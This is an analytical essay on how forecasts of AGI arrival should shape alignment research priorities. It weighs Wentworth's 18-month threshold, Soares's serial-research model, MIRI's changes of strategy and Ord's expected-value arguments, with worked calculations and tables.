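Nathan Helm-Burger's *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (2022) responds to Wentworth's essay. Helm-Burger mostly agreed with both thresholds but rejected the conclusion. On current trends, he expected AGI in about 10 years, give or take five. He also saw a roughly 5% chance that within five years someone would build an AI able to improve itself without significant extra investment in computing power, and perhaps a 10% chance in the five years after that. He thought that once the AI began improving itself, people would have at best a month or two before it became uncontrollably powerful. Such an AI would probably come from outside mainstream machine learning, for instance from a group copying the brain's abilities without its capacity for compassion, or from a small team that found a much better algorithm.

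Helm-Burger argued that mentoring and research that needs many hours of sequential work have a lower expected value because there might be as little as five years left. He wanted people to build a secure facility for testing dangerous AI, with a set of safety tests that academics could use for free.

A 5% chance lowers the value of slow work, but usually not by enough to change the choice. By the inequality in the previous section, practical work is the better choice only if the good it does in the early case is more than 19 times the slow project's advantage in the late case. A cheap precaution that nobody else is taking, perhaps a testing facility, might meet that standard. But Helm-Burger also argued that researchers would need the facility eventually, so building it too soon would waste nothing. His main recommendation therefore depends less on the date than his title suggests.

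### When no near-term approach can work

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short post on the same forum, argues for long-term research even if time is probably short. The post's example is a researcher who believes that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe in the near term and that no available approach can make this less likely. On these assumptions, near-term work would achieve nothing, so she should work on larger projects that may take many years, even though a catastrophe will probably stop her from finishing them. The same reasoning supports recruiting researchers and building up the field.

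The argument is valid however short timelines are, as long as there is some chance that AGI arrives late. But it relies on near-term work being worth nothing, or very close to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives before the long-term project is usable. If near-term work would achieve nothing in that case, any advantage in the remaining 10% justifies the long-term project. If near-term work would instead cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in the early case, the long-term project has to beat it by more than nine points in the late case. If near-term work would cut the risk by five points, the long-term project has to beat it by more than 45 points.

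In a note, the post's author says he does not hold this view. He thinks some approaches may plausibly work in the near term, favours funding a variety of projects, and considers an unpromising near-term attempt better than doing nothing. A commenter objected that nobody could be justified in believing the premise with confidence, because people had hardly tried any near-term approaches.

Wentworth's argument needs a weaker premise. He only has to show that foundational work does more good than the alternatives while there is time for it, not that the alternatives do no good. His conclusion therefore stops applying once takeoff may be less than 18 months away, when he too would want people to build something from the ideas they have.

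### The 18-month rule in late 2026

In the comments on his 2022 essay, Wentworth said that timelines matter only when there is a "nontrivial probability of takeoff on the order of 18 months". He added that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff would not come so soon. Some prominent forecasters are no longer so confident. The following application of his rule to their dates is this report's inference, not something Wentworth has published.

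Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November 2026, so an eighteen-month window starting then ends on 10 May 2028. They put the chance of AI that surpasses top experts before 2028 at 35% or more, and they expect a superhuman AI researcher, arguably the start of takeoff, in 2027. Wentworth never put a number on "nontrivial", but 35% must exceed it. Mowshowitz's slightly more cautious estimate also falls within the window.

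Other forecasters expect AGI later. Before METR's November report, Ord's distribution implied less than a 10% chance within 18 months, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI decades later. Success at programming also may not mean takeoff is close. Wiblin pointed out in July that programming is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do as they automate it. AI could take many more years to automate messier tasks that take a long time.

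So what a researcher should do under the rule now depends on whose forecast she accepts. With Ord's dates she could mostly carry on with foundational work, but with the November dates she should help build, test and deploy the best known measures, much as Hobbhahn recommends. Her slow project also needs a much larger advantage to be a better choice than practical work. With Helm-Burger's 5%, it needed an advantage of only about 0.05 times the good that practical work would do in the early case. If there is a 35% to 65% chance that AGI arrives before 2028, even a project that would first be useful at the start of 2028 needs an advantage of between 0.54 and 1.9 times that good.

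The margin in Wentworth's estimate now matters a great deal. To finish by the start of 2028, a team that needs 18 months would have had to begin in July 2026. A team that needs 12 months has to begin in January 2027, and one that needs six can continue its research until July 2027. AI agents may well have shortened the programming, but not necessarily the testing or the work of persuading company leaders.

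The rule also needs forecasts that give 18 months' warning. The AI Futures Project had grown somewhat more confident in its dates when it published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, and Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was still more than 28 months away. Someone applying the rule to that median would have kept working on foundations, then learned less than three months later that the time to switch might already have passed. People who build AI can change their forecasts just as fast. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that they were transforming his profession.

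A commenter named ryan_b noticed part of this difficulty in 2022. He objected to a researcher counting down from an old forecast and starting to build when 18 months remained. He thought she should instead check whether the developments behind the forecast were on track. That would at least give her something to watch between forecasts, though METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed surprised people who were watching closely.

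By contrast, more forecasters agree that the five-year threshold has been crossed. Five years from late 2026 is late 2031. The Metaculus median of November 2030 falls before that, as did the median Kokotajlo gave in March for AI that matches top experts. Anyone who accepts those dates can no longer use Wentworth's 2022 reasoning to justify a large investment in people who need five years of training, though Ord, whose median is 2038, still could.

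Lifland and colleagues themselves conclude that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They call for frontier development to pause or at least slow substantially, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. If that lengthened timelines by several years, foundational research would again be the better choice under Wentworth's rule.

### Wentworth's plan since 2021

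*The Plan* introduced the threshold as 18 to 24 months. At the time, Wentworth's median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and he gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time. He expected alignment research to mature within about five years into a field with agreed questions and tools. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months on his algorithms for extracting abstractions, then applied them to reading neural networks.

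He repeated the threshold almost word for word in the 2023 version. He added only that, ideally, somebody should always be building a safety scheme from the best current ideas in case time runs out, although this should not be the field's main focus.

His outlook had darkened by the December 2024 update. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon mature, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". His timelines now had two peaks, depending on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would become able to improve themselves without human help. His best guess was that they would not, and that AGI was about ten years away. If they did, he expected AGI in two to three years. In that case, he thought any good outcome would probably require AI to do much of the alignment research, and the main obstacle would be people's understanding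 of the problem.

Events since then favour the earlier peak. Wentworth wrote that if the excitement about reasoning models was misplaced, an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment, was likely within a year or so, but none came. Wiblin reports that on an index combining 40 tests of AI ability, progress sped up two- to threefold when reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and was still at that pace in mid-2026. He put the industry's capital spending for 2026 at around $600 billion. Two to three years from December 2024 is December 2026 to December 2027, close to the dates that Lifland and colleagues now give.

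Wentworth's latest annual update, dated 31 December 2025, changes the plan very little. He and Lorell had moved on from their earlier mathematical results and were looking for the next step towards a theory of abstraction. He does not restate the 18-to-24-month threshold but refers readers to the 2023 version for the full argument. If timelines are short, he writes, they would need to hand some work to AI but would still mostly work on foundations "until very late in the game", because people must understand the subject to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. He gives no new dates for AGI, and a reader asked in the comments how his timelines had changed.

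## The case that foundational research needs years that cannot be compressed

Wentworth's rule allows time for engineers to build a safety measure, but the idea behind the measure may also take a minimum time to develop. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, thinks some of the necessary research could take decades and that adding staff would hardly speed it up. He considers serial time the scarce resource, meaning the calendar time research takes because researchers must finish one step before starting the next. Ord had described a similar idea in 2014, calling it serial depth.

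### Soares's model

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares argues that work that makes AI more capable can be a terrible trade even if it advances alignment more, which is how some researchers defend it. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not finish any of them sooner.

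If AGI is 26 years away and work on the four pieces begins now, that work will finish in year 25, a year before AGI arrives. Suppose a new project would complete all 900 parallel person-years, nine-tenths of the total work, but bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive in year 24, a year before the four pieces could be finished. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence".

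In this model, the length of the longest piece matters far more than the total. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four each doing a 25-year piece and the other 36 doing one five-year piece after another. Hiring more researchers would not shorten this. If the 100 serial person-years instead came in ten pieces of ten years each, the total would still be 1,000, but the project that takes two years off the time available would leave 24 years for work that needs ten. The project would then do no harm, and it would help a great deal if researchers were scarce.

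One reader asked whether building AGI also requires long stretches of serial work. If it does, speeding up only the parallel part doesn't bring AGI any closer, and the trade has no downside. Soares says his actual view is more complicated than the model. The 25 years are an illustration, and he draws on the history of science to argue for a number of that size.

### Why concepts might take longer than observations

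Soares's clearest example of parallel work is "AI psychologizing". If researchers had an artificial mind in front of them and good tools for looking inside it, many of them could each study a part and pool the results, without waiting for one another. But a theorist trying to say what it means for a system to have a goal can't divide the question among a hundred colleagues, because she doesn't yet know what its parts are.

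He thinks technical fields often start from slightly wrong concepts. One generation develops the flawed framework, and the next learns it early enough to notice its flaws and invent a better one. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts people could complete them in five years, however important the field had become, and he thinks even 25 years would be fast.

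*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes how such work eventually becomes easier to share. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed that intuition in equations, which other physicists could build on quickly. On this account, a field can absorb large numbers of people only after someone has done this slow early work.

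Soares also observes that leading alignment researchers seldom speed each other up. Each new one tends to follow a different intuition, so Wentworth's arrival, for instance, did little to speed up Paul Christiano's programme. Good assistants and support might double one leader's pace, but Soares says he has tried several ways of getting a group of research leaders to advance a single programme much faster, and failed. If every promising path takes 30 years, recruiting more leaders adds paths without shortening any of them.

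Wentworth grants that paths differ in length, and this could matter more than he allows. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, independently of the others. Five approaches give a 23% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give 92%. Adding people to try more approaches would then greatly shorten the expected wait, even if nobody worked faster. But the approaches may not be independent. If Wentworth is right that a few subproblems hinder most approaches, many of the fifty will get stuck on the same ones.

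### Whether alignment is that kind of problem

A commenter objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, where work is harder to do in parallel than in almost any other human activity. Engineers can divide their work much more easily, the commenter argued, citing the rapid technological progress made in wartime. Another participant replied that Soares's examples were chosen for a reason. Alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, because researchers don't know what solving it would involve even in principle. Once they do, the participant said, huge numbers of engineers could help.

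*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), a MIRI essay, argues that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into working technology but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. One apparent success is Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that players who know they reason alike should cooperate because they will all reach the same decision. Researchers have since given the idea a mathematical form and done a little of the engineering.

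The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, but it began in 1942, after physicists had discovered nuclear fission and worked out that a chain reaction was possible. The project is evidence that a government can develop a known principle quickly, but not that it could have hurried the discovery.

The dispute depends on whether alignment still lacks its basic principle. Hobbhahn's plan treats the first dangerous systems largely as an engineering problem. Another of Soares's readers suggested that a "craft" of alignment, without a comprehensive theory, might be good enough for AI at about human level. If so, researchers don't have to finish the 25-year pieces before AGI, though they might still need to finish them before superintelligence.

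Another objection is that researchers can't give priority to serial work unless they can identify it, and they may learn how to do that only from the results of parallel work. A reader gave an example from the study of neural networks' internals. The patterns learned by a small network that recognises handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those learned by a much larger network trained on photographs mostly make sense to people. In that case, the safety research required building a more capable system first. Soares doubts that this justifies waiting for AGI before doing the hard thinking, since he expects at most a handful of years between the first crude AGI and the deadline.

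The minimum time may also shrink as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide research as a technology in its own right. It describes progress as limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the means of dividing work and combining the results, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Better coordination would speed up work that people already know how to divide, but whether AI can also do the conceptual steps faster is a separate question. Not everyone accepts that safety research is unusually serial. One answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to a podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim.

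### Starting early or seeking more time

Soares's model can support opposite advice depending on how far away AGI is. If AGI is 40 years away, researchers can put off the pieces that take 25 years for up to 15 years. If it is 26 years away, they have to start those pieces almost immediately and should leave the parallel work until later, when more people can help. If it is 20 years away, they will be five years short even if they start today, so foundational research cannot succeed on its own and the useful thing to do is delay AGI by at least five years.

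Nobody knows the date, so a researcher has to weigh these cases by their probability. A 25-year project begun at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2051. The median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about a 60% chance that it would finish in time. On the November dates from Lifland and colleagues, it would be more than 20 years late. Even under the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, it would be 11 years late, though that plan relies on AI to do much of the research.

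In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably does what is good for people, depends on mathematical insight. He thought people could assemble an unfriendly AI from many separately developed parts, with a lot of help from faster computers. Economic growth pays for more researchers and more computers, so he expected it to speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He would have preferred a world that had until 2055 to one that had until 2035. He didn't propose that anyone try to slow the economy, which he thought would be risky and achieve very little.

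One critic counted the claims this argument needs and put the chance that they were all true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that a long enough list of conditions can make any event look impossible, including a moon landing, and he put the odds that friendly AI was the harder of the two to parallelise between two and four to one. A more damaging objection seems to be that the computer chip industry probably already had so much money that more would not have sped it up, whereas safety research had hardly any. A field with a few dozen people can gain a lot from growth before it reaches the limit that Soares describes, so faster growth might have helped safety research more than it helped chipmakers.

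### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has followed both kinds of advice. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this assumption was wrong. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in reducing existential risk, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its priority.

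Open Philanthropy's October 2013 transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, records MIRI's reasons. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI would find people who could map the theoretical problems ahead and raise the money to pay them. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave a wider range of reasons. For example, he expected that technical problems would attract more capable people than strategy did, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by people who had tried to design a safe system.

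The participants disagreed about whether designers had to build safety in from the beginning. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people had done, the later in the design they could add its results. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a finished system. He thought that "maybe with an additional 50 years of research" people could get something useful out of a system that had evolved its own rules for modifying itself. If he was right, safety theory has to be ready before developers choose their designs, which may be years before AGI.

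By 2017, shorter timelines were changing MIRI's research. *2017 Updates and Strategy* explains that MIRI's staff had become moderately more confident that AGI would arrive before 2035, partly because the Go-playing program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any great conceptual advance. They still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not arrive by then. But an earlier date meant that some lines of research would no longer produce useful results in time, and that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

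MIRI therefore began a programme that needed far more engineering, partly in an attempt to compress serial work. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern neural networks. In the *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and described progress in the new programme as "more scalable in researcher hours". Good software engineers, and not only an unusual kind of mathematician, could now speed up MIRI's work by building systems that let the researchers test their intuitions quickly.

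In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They had been moving too slowly, given when they expected AGI and how hard they thought alignment was. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it and that year produced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

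After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed direction again in 2023. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced the change in January 2024 and ranks policy and communications above research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the halt should last "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

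The update reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from autumn 2023. Their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. One answer of 52 years raised the mean, and the majority said less than ten. Under Wentworth's rule, nine years is ample because it leaves more than seven for foundational research before engineers must start building. In Soares's model, nine years is 16 years too short. MIRI and Wentworth drew different conclusions from similar dates because they disagreed about how long the research takes and how useful it is when half finished.

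Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented from the new ranking in a note to the update. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers, and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, drawing partly on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

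### What became of the foundational researchers

MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic about this research "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal and financial umbrella but decided against it.

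Abram Demski, who left MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet secured a grant, and he asked readers for monthly donations. He planned to continue much the same research, mainly on when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. In the forum discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, an organiser reported that the new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) had applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received only small amounts, and that the former members were still mostly applying individually.

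At the end of 2025, MIRI was working mostly on communications and governance, while still supporting "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", according to its fundraising post. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the money from its December fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. So far, donors have been much more willing to fund MIRI's attempt to gain time than its former researchers' attempt to do foundational research in that time.

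### Whether MIRI gave up too soon

MIRI's failure in 2020 is weak evidence that foundational research takes decades. Soares could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI also kept most of the work private in case it helped others build dangerous AI, and Demski thinks this slowed research considerably by depriving people of feedback. MIRI also did not find out what a large agent foundations team could do, because it did not try to expand the one it had.

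A commenter on the 2024 update thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. She estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. She pointed out that conceptual progress can look like one person "doing some weird thing over there" until it suddenly makes sense to everyone else, as happened with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and with Einstein in 1905. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light, before Einstein discarded the idea of absolute rest on which the search depended.

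These cases show that outsiders can tell little about when a breakthrough is coming, but they don't show that the work was quick. Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Einstein said that special relativity grew out of a puzzle about chasing a beam of light, which had occurred to him at sixteen, ten years before he published the theory. But a long piece of work need not be starting now, since somebody may already be twenty years into it.

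MIRI's forecasts of its own progress suggest that surprises are common on a smaller scale. For 2015 and 2016, it predicted its progress in five research areas on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), then scored the results. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right. The biggest miss was in 2016, on how an agent can reason about a successor more capable than itself, where MIRI predicted a 1 and later gave itself a 4. A group that cannot foresee a good year in its own field should not be very confident that the next ten years will be unproductive.

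MIRI's decision to drop its agent foundations team also raised the question of what a pause would be for. A commenter on the June newsletter argued that a pause is useful only if the extra time is used for something specific, so MIRI should keep funding research on the problems it wants solved. Another said the aim was to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights, which is zero if either is zero. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still funds some alignment research and might fund more. Its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but they thought it was better for the work to exist.

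Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time a halt would provide differently. They think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They want humanity to first make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave the problem to them. That might shorten the research, but it adds another long project before it. In Soares's model, a 25-year piece of research that is interrupted is no further along when the halt ends than when the halt began. If there is a fair chance that today's theorists are on the right track, paying a handful of them to continue costs little compared with any halt.

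David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued in 2023 that it was premature to consider timelines too short for mathematical safety research. He noted that the claim that only years remain assumes governments will fail to slow AI down. He also thought that short timelines make every approach less likely to work, so they don't count against mathematics in particular. Theory can help before it is complete, because many practical research programmes investigate dangers that theorists identified years earlier. Few of the people suited to this work would be equally useful in machine learning, so stopping it would free little talent for other work.

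He also argued that human oversight and limits on deployment might keep AGI under control for a decade or even two, but would not be enough for superintelligence. Mathematical research finished too late for AGI could therefore still be in time for the greater danger. This argument depends on a long takeoff. If takeoff is closer to the 28 months that Metaculus users expect, researchers would gain little time. His point about talent is stronger because it applies whatever the timeline.

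Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has made important contributions to decision theory, argues that alignment research should start now even if AGI is a century or more away, because the safest approaches require answers to hard philosophical problems that might take that long to solve. He called waiting for a clear sign that AGI was ten years off "pretty hopeless". In a forum exchange from around 2019, a sceptic suggested saving resources until they had grown and people could see what the dangerous systems looked like. Dai replied that this might work for money but not for researchers, since someone who declines to work on alignment today does not cause more people to work on it later. He also expected plenty of money to be available once the warning signs were clear, so donors who saved would be adding funds when there were already too few qualified people to pay.

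Dai's argument implies that a distant AGI date is no reason to delay research that takes long enough, though people usually treat it as one. But if the philosophical problems need a century, almost every forecast published in 2026 leaves too little time to solve them, even if people start now. In that case, Dai suggested looking harder at other approaches, since one of them might turn out to be just as safe without the answers.

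## The case for dividing effort across early and late arrival dates

Jurkovic tells researchers to plan as if AGI were three years away, while Dai wants work to start now on problems that might take a century. Toby Ord thinks the field needs both kinds of work because the arrival date is too uncertain to justify leaving either out. Much of his argument is about expected value. A project that takes several years loses some expected value because AI may arrive before it is finished, but the loss is often smaller than people fear, and a good enough project can make up for it.

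### Why Ord plans for many dates at once

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree, people should spread their probability over a wide range of AI arrival dates. Someone who is confident in a narrow range has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees with her is mistaken, even though equally well-informed people will be closer to the truth than she is about half the time. Most of those experts are also unsure. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the three distributions overlapped a lot. By March 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

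Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A government minister might hear that every date from next year to the 2050s is credible and pick the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The minister might instead wait for the experts to agree, but they probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

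People who accept a broad distribution can still disagree about how much probability to put on the next few years. Ord puts about a one in five chance on transformative AI arriving within five years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to the essay, gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and said that deferring to other experts hardly changed his view. His milestone comes earlier than Ord's, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Both distributions are broad, but they have very different implications for someone considering a five-year project. Ord's numbers also predate METR's November report. When Wiblin interviewed him in July, his median was still 2038, though he said he couldn't rule out nine months.

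### How much of its value a slow project keeps

Suppose a project will do an amount of good *V* if it pays off before transformative AI arrives, and no good otherwise. If *F*(*T*) is the probability that AI has arrived by the payoff time *T*, the project's expected value is

(1 − *F*(*T*)) × *V*.

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, including a further year or more for it to influence people. If there is a one in five chance that AI arrives in that time, the book keeps 80% of its value. It therefore has to be only 1.25 times as good as something that has its effect immediately to be worth as much. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

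The same calculation is much less favourable with a shorter distribution. For projects begun in March 2026, Kokotajlo's figures from that month imply the following:

| Payoff date | Years needed | Value kept | Times better than immediate work it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | just under 3 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 2030 (median) | about 4 | 50% | 2 |
| January 2033 | just under 7 | 37% | 2.7 |
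| January 2037 | just under 11 | 24% | 4.2 |

On these figures, Ord's five-year book would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. One of Soares's 25-year pieces of research would keep about 10%, so it would have to be ten times as good as work with immediate results to be worth as much. But few practical projects produce results immediately. An eleven-year project has to be about three times as good as one that takes almost three years.

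This is the inequality from the case for existing plans, with the added assumption that practical work does the same good whenever AI arrives. That assumption favours practical work, because a measure designed for one company's current models could be worth much less by 2035. Ord expects the world to have changed by then in ways that matter for safety, perhaps with other companies in the lead after a bubble has burst, and with China ahead in chips because export controls pushed it to build its own industry.

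The rule also undervalues research that finishes late, which Ord expects AI to disrupt but not necessarily to make worthless. If a late result still does a quarter of the good it would have done on time, then on Kokotajlo's March figures the eleven-year project keeps 43% of its value, up from 24%, and has to be only 2.3 times as good as immediate work.

Ord adds a correction in the other direction, in favor of immediate work. AI safety and governance get less attention now than they will later, which gives direct work done now an extra advantage. He thinks this advantage is sometimes larger than the loss from finishing too late. If it doubled the value of immediate work, his book would have to be 2.5 times as good, even on his own timelines. The correction most weakens the case for training and career-building, which delay a person's contribution until the field is more crowded. It seems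 to weaken the case for foundational research less, since a theorist who starts today is already working on a neglected problem.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He made the point more strongly in July, as Wiblin reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), arguing that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this matters little if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

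Ord has seen projects with such large multipliers. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. About ten years ago, he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, where hundreds of people now work.

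But Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded. The *V* in his rule has to include the chance that a project fails for reasons unrelated to timelines, as MIRI's engineering-heavy programme did. A foundational project that would do 100 times as much good as practical work if it succeeded, but has a one in fifty chance of success, is worth twice as much before any allowance for timelines. If it takes five years, Ord's distribution reduces that to 1.6 times as much, so it is still the better choice. If it takes seven, Kokotajlo's March figures reduce it to about 0.74 times as much, so practical work is better. Ord's successes also grew by recruiting people, and a theory of agents doesn't necessarily attract anyone.

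### What is worth doing early

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, from July 2014, starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have been a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. If she had waited, she could have used that knowledge to choose better work.

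Four other effects favour an early start:

- **Course setting:** if a field is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from changing direction sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** people who acquire a skill early have more years to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits for longer.
- **Growth:** money invested or people recruited now can produce more money and people later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of later work.
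- **Serial depth:** some research has many stages that people must complete in order.

He was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested that people needed to start only a couple of years ahead, far less than Soares later proposed.

Ord thought that doing research on specific risks in 2014 rather than later might plausibly reduce its expected value to less than a tenth, while doing work on growth or direction in 2014 might multiply its expected value by ten. He recommended concentrating on growth, skills and direction for the next decade, then moving towards research on specific risks. He allowed some early research where it would show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

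His advice assumed that human-level AI was decades away. In a survey he cites, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers said 2050. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024. Today's researchers can study systems that may closely resemble the first dangerous ones, so they have less to gain by waiting for a clearer view. There is also less time for recruiting to multiply anyone's efforts. His 2014 argument now favours direct work if timelines are short.

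Foundational research doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is specific research on a distant problem, so it is vulnerable to nearsightedness, as MIRI's abandoned programme shows. But it also sets the field's course if it reveals which approaches to alignment can work, and Soares would say it has more serial depth than almost anything else. Wentworth's preference for subproblems that many approaches share can be understood as an attempt to reduce the nearsightedness, since solving one should be useful for several kinds of AI.

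### Why the same work can do more good at one date than another

The payoff rule treats all arrival dates after *T* alike, but some projects are much more useful for one arrival date than another. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord gave the example of starting a European alternative to the American AI companies. There is no point in doing this if transformative AI is two years away, but it might be the most important thing anyone could do if transformative AI is ten years away.

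An effort's leverage at a given date is the good it would do if AI arrived then. People often say that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, because few others will have prepared and the risk of AI taking over will be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, accepts both points but argues that preventing a takeover does more good if the future it saves is a better one, and that how good that future would be may also depend on the date.

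Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably do it. Better software will drive a rapid takeoff, governments will have done little to prepare, and safety organisations will have more money than they can usefully spend. If it happens by the end of 2035, society will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and China might be ahead. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, takeoff will probably be slower, and researchers may have human-level AI to help them for a long period.

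They separate two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to lower the chance of an AI takeover, and its value is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

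To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, each of them guessed the chance that humanity would avoid four kinds of failure and end up with something close to the best possible future. They multiplied the four probabilities together:

| Chance of success (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
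| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. They think extreme concentration of power is a greater danger if AI arrives in 2027, because takeoff would be faster, and that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. The note gives 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045, but they multiply to about 0.16. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045 by her estimates, not the reported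 1.93.

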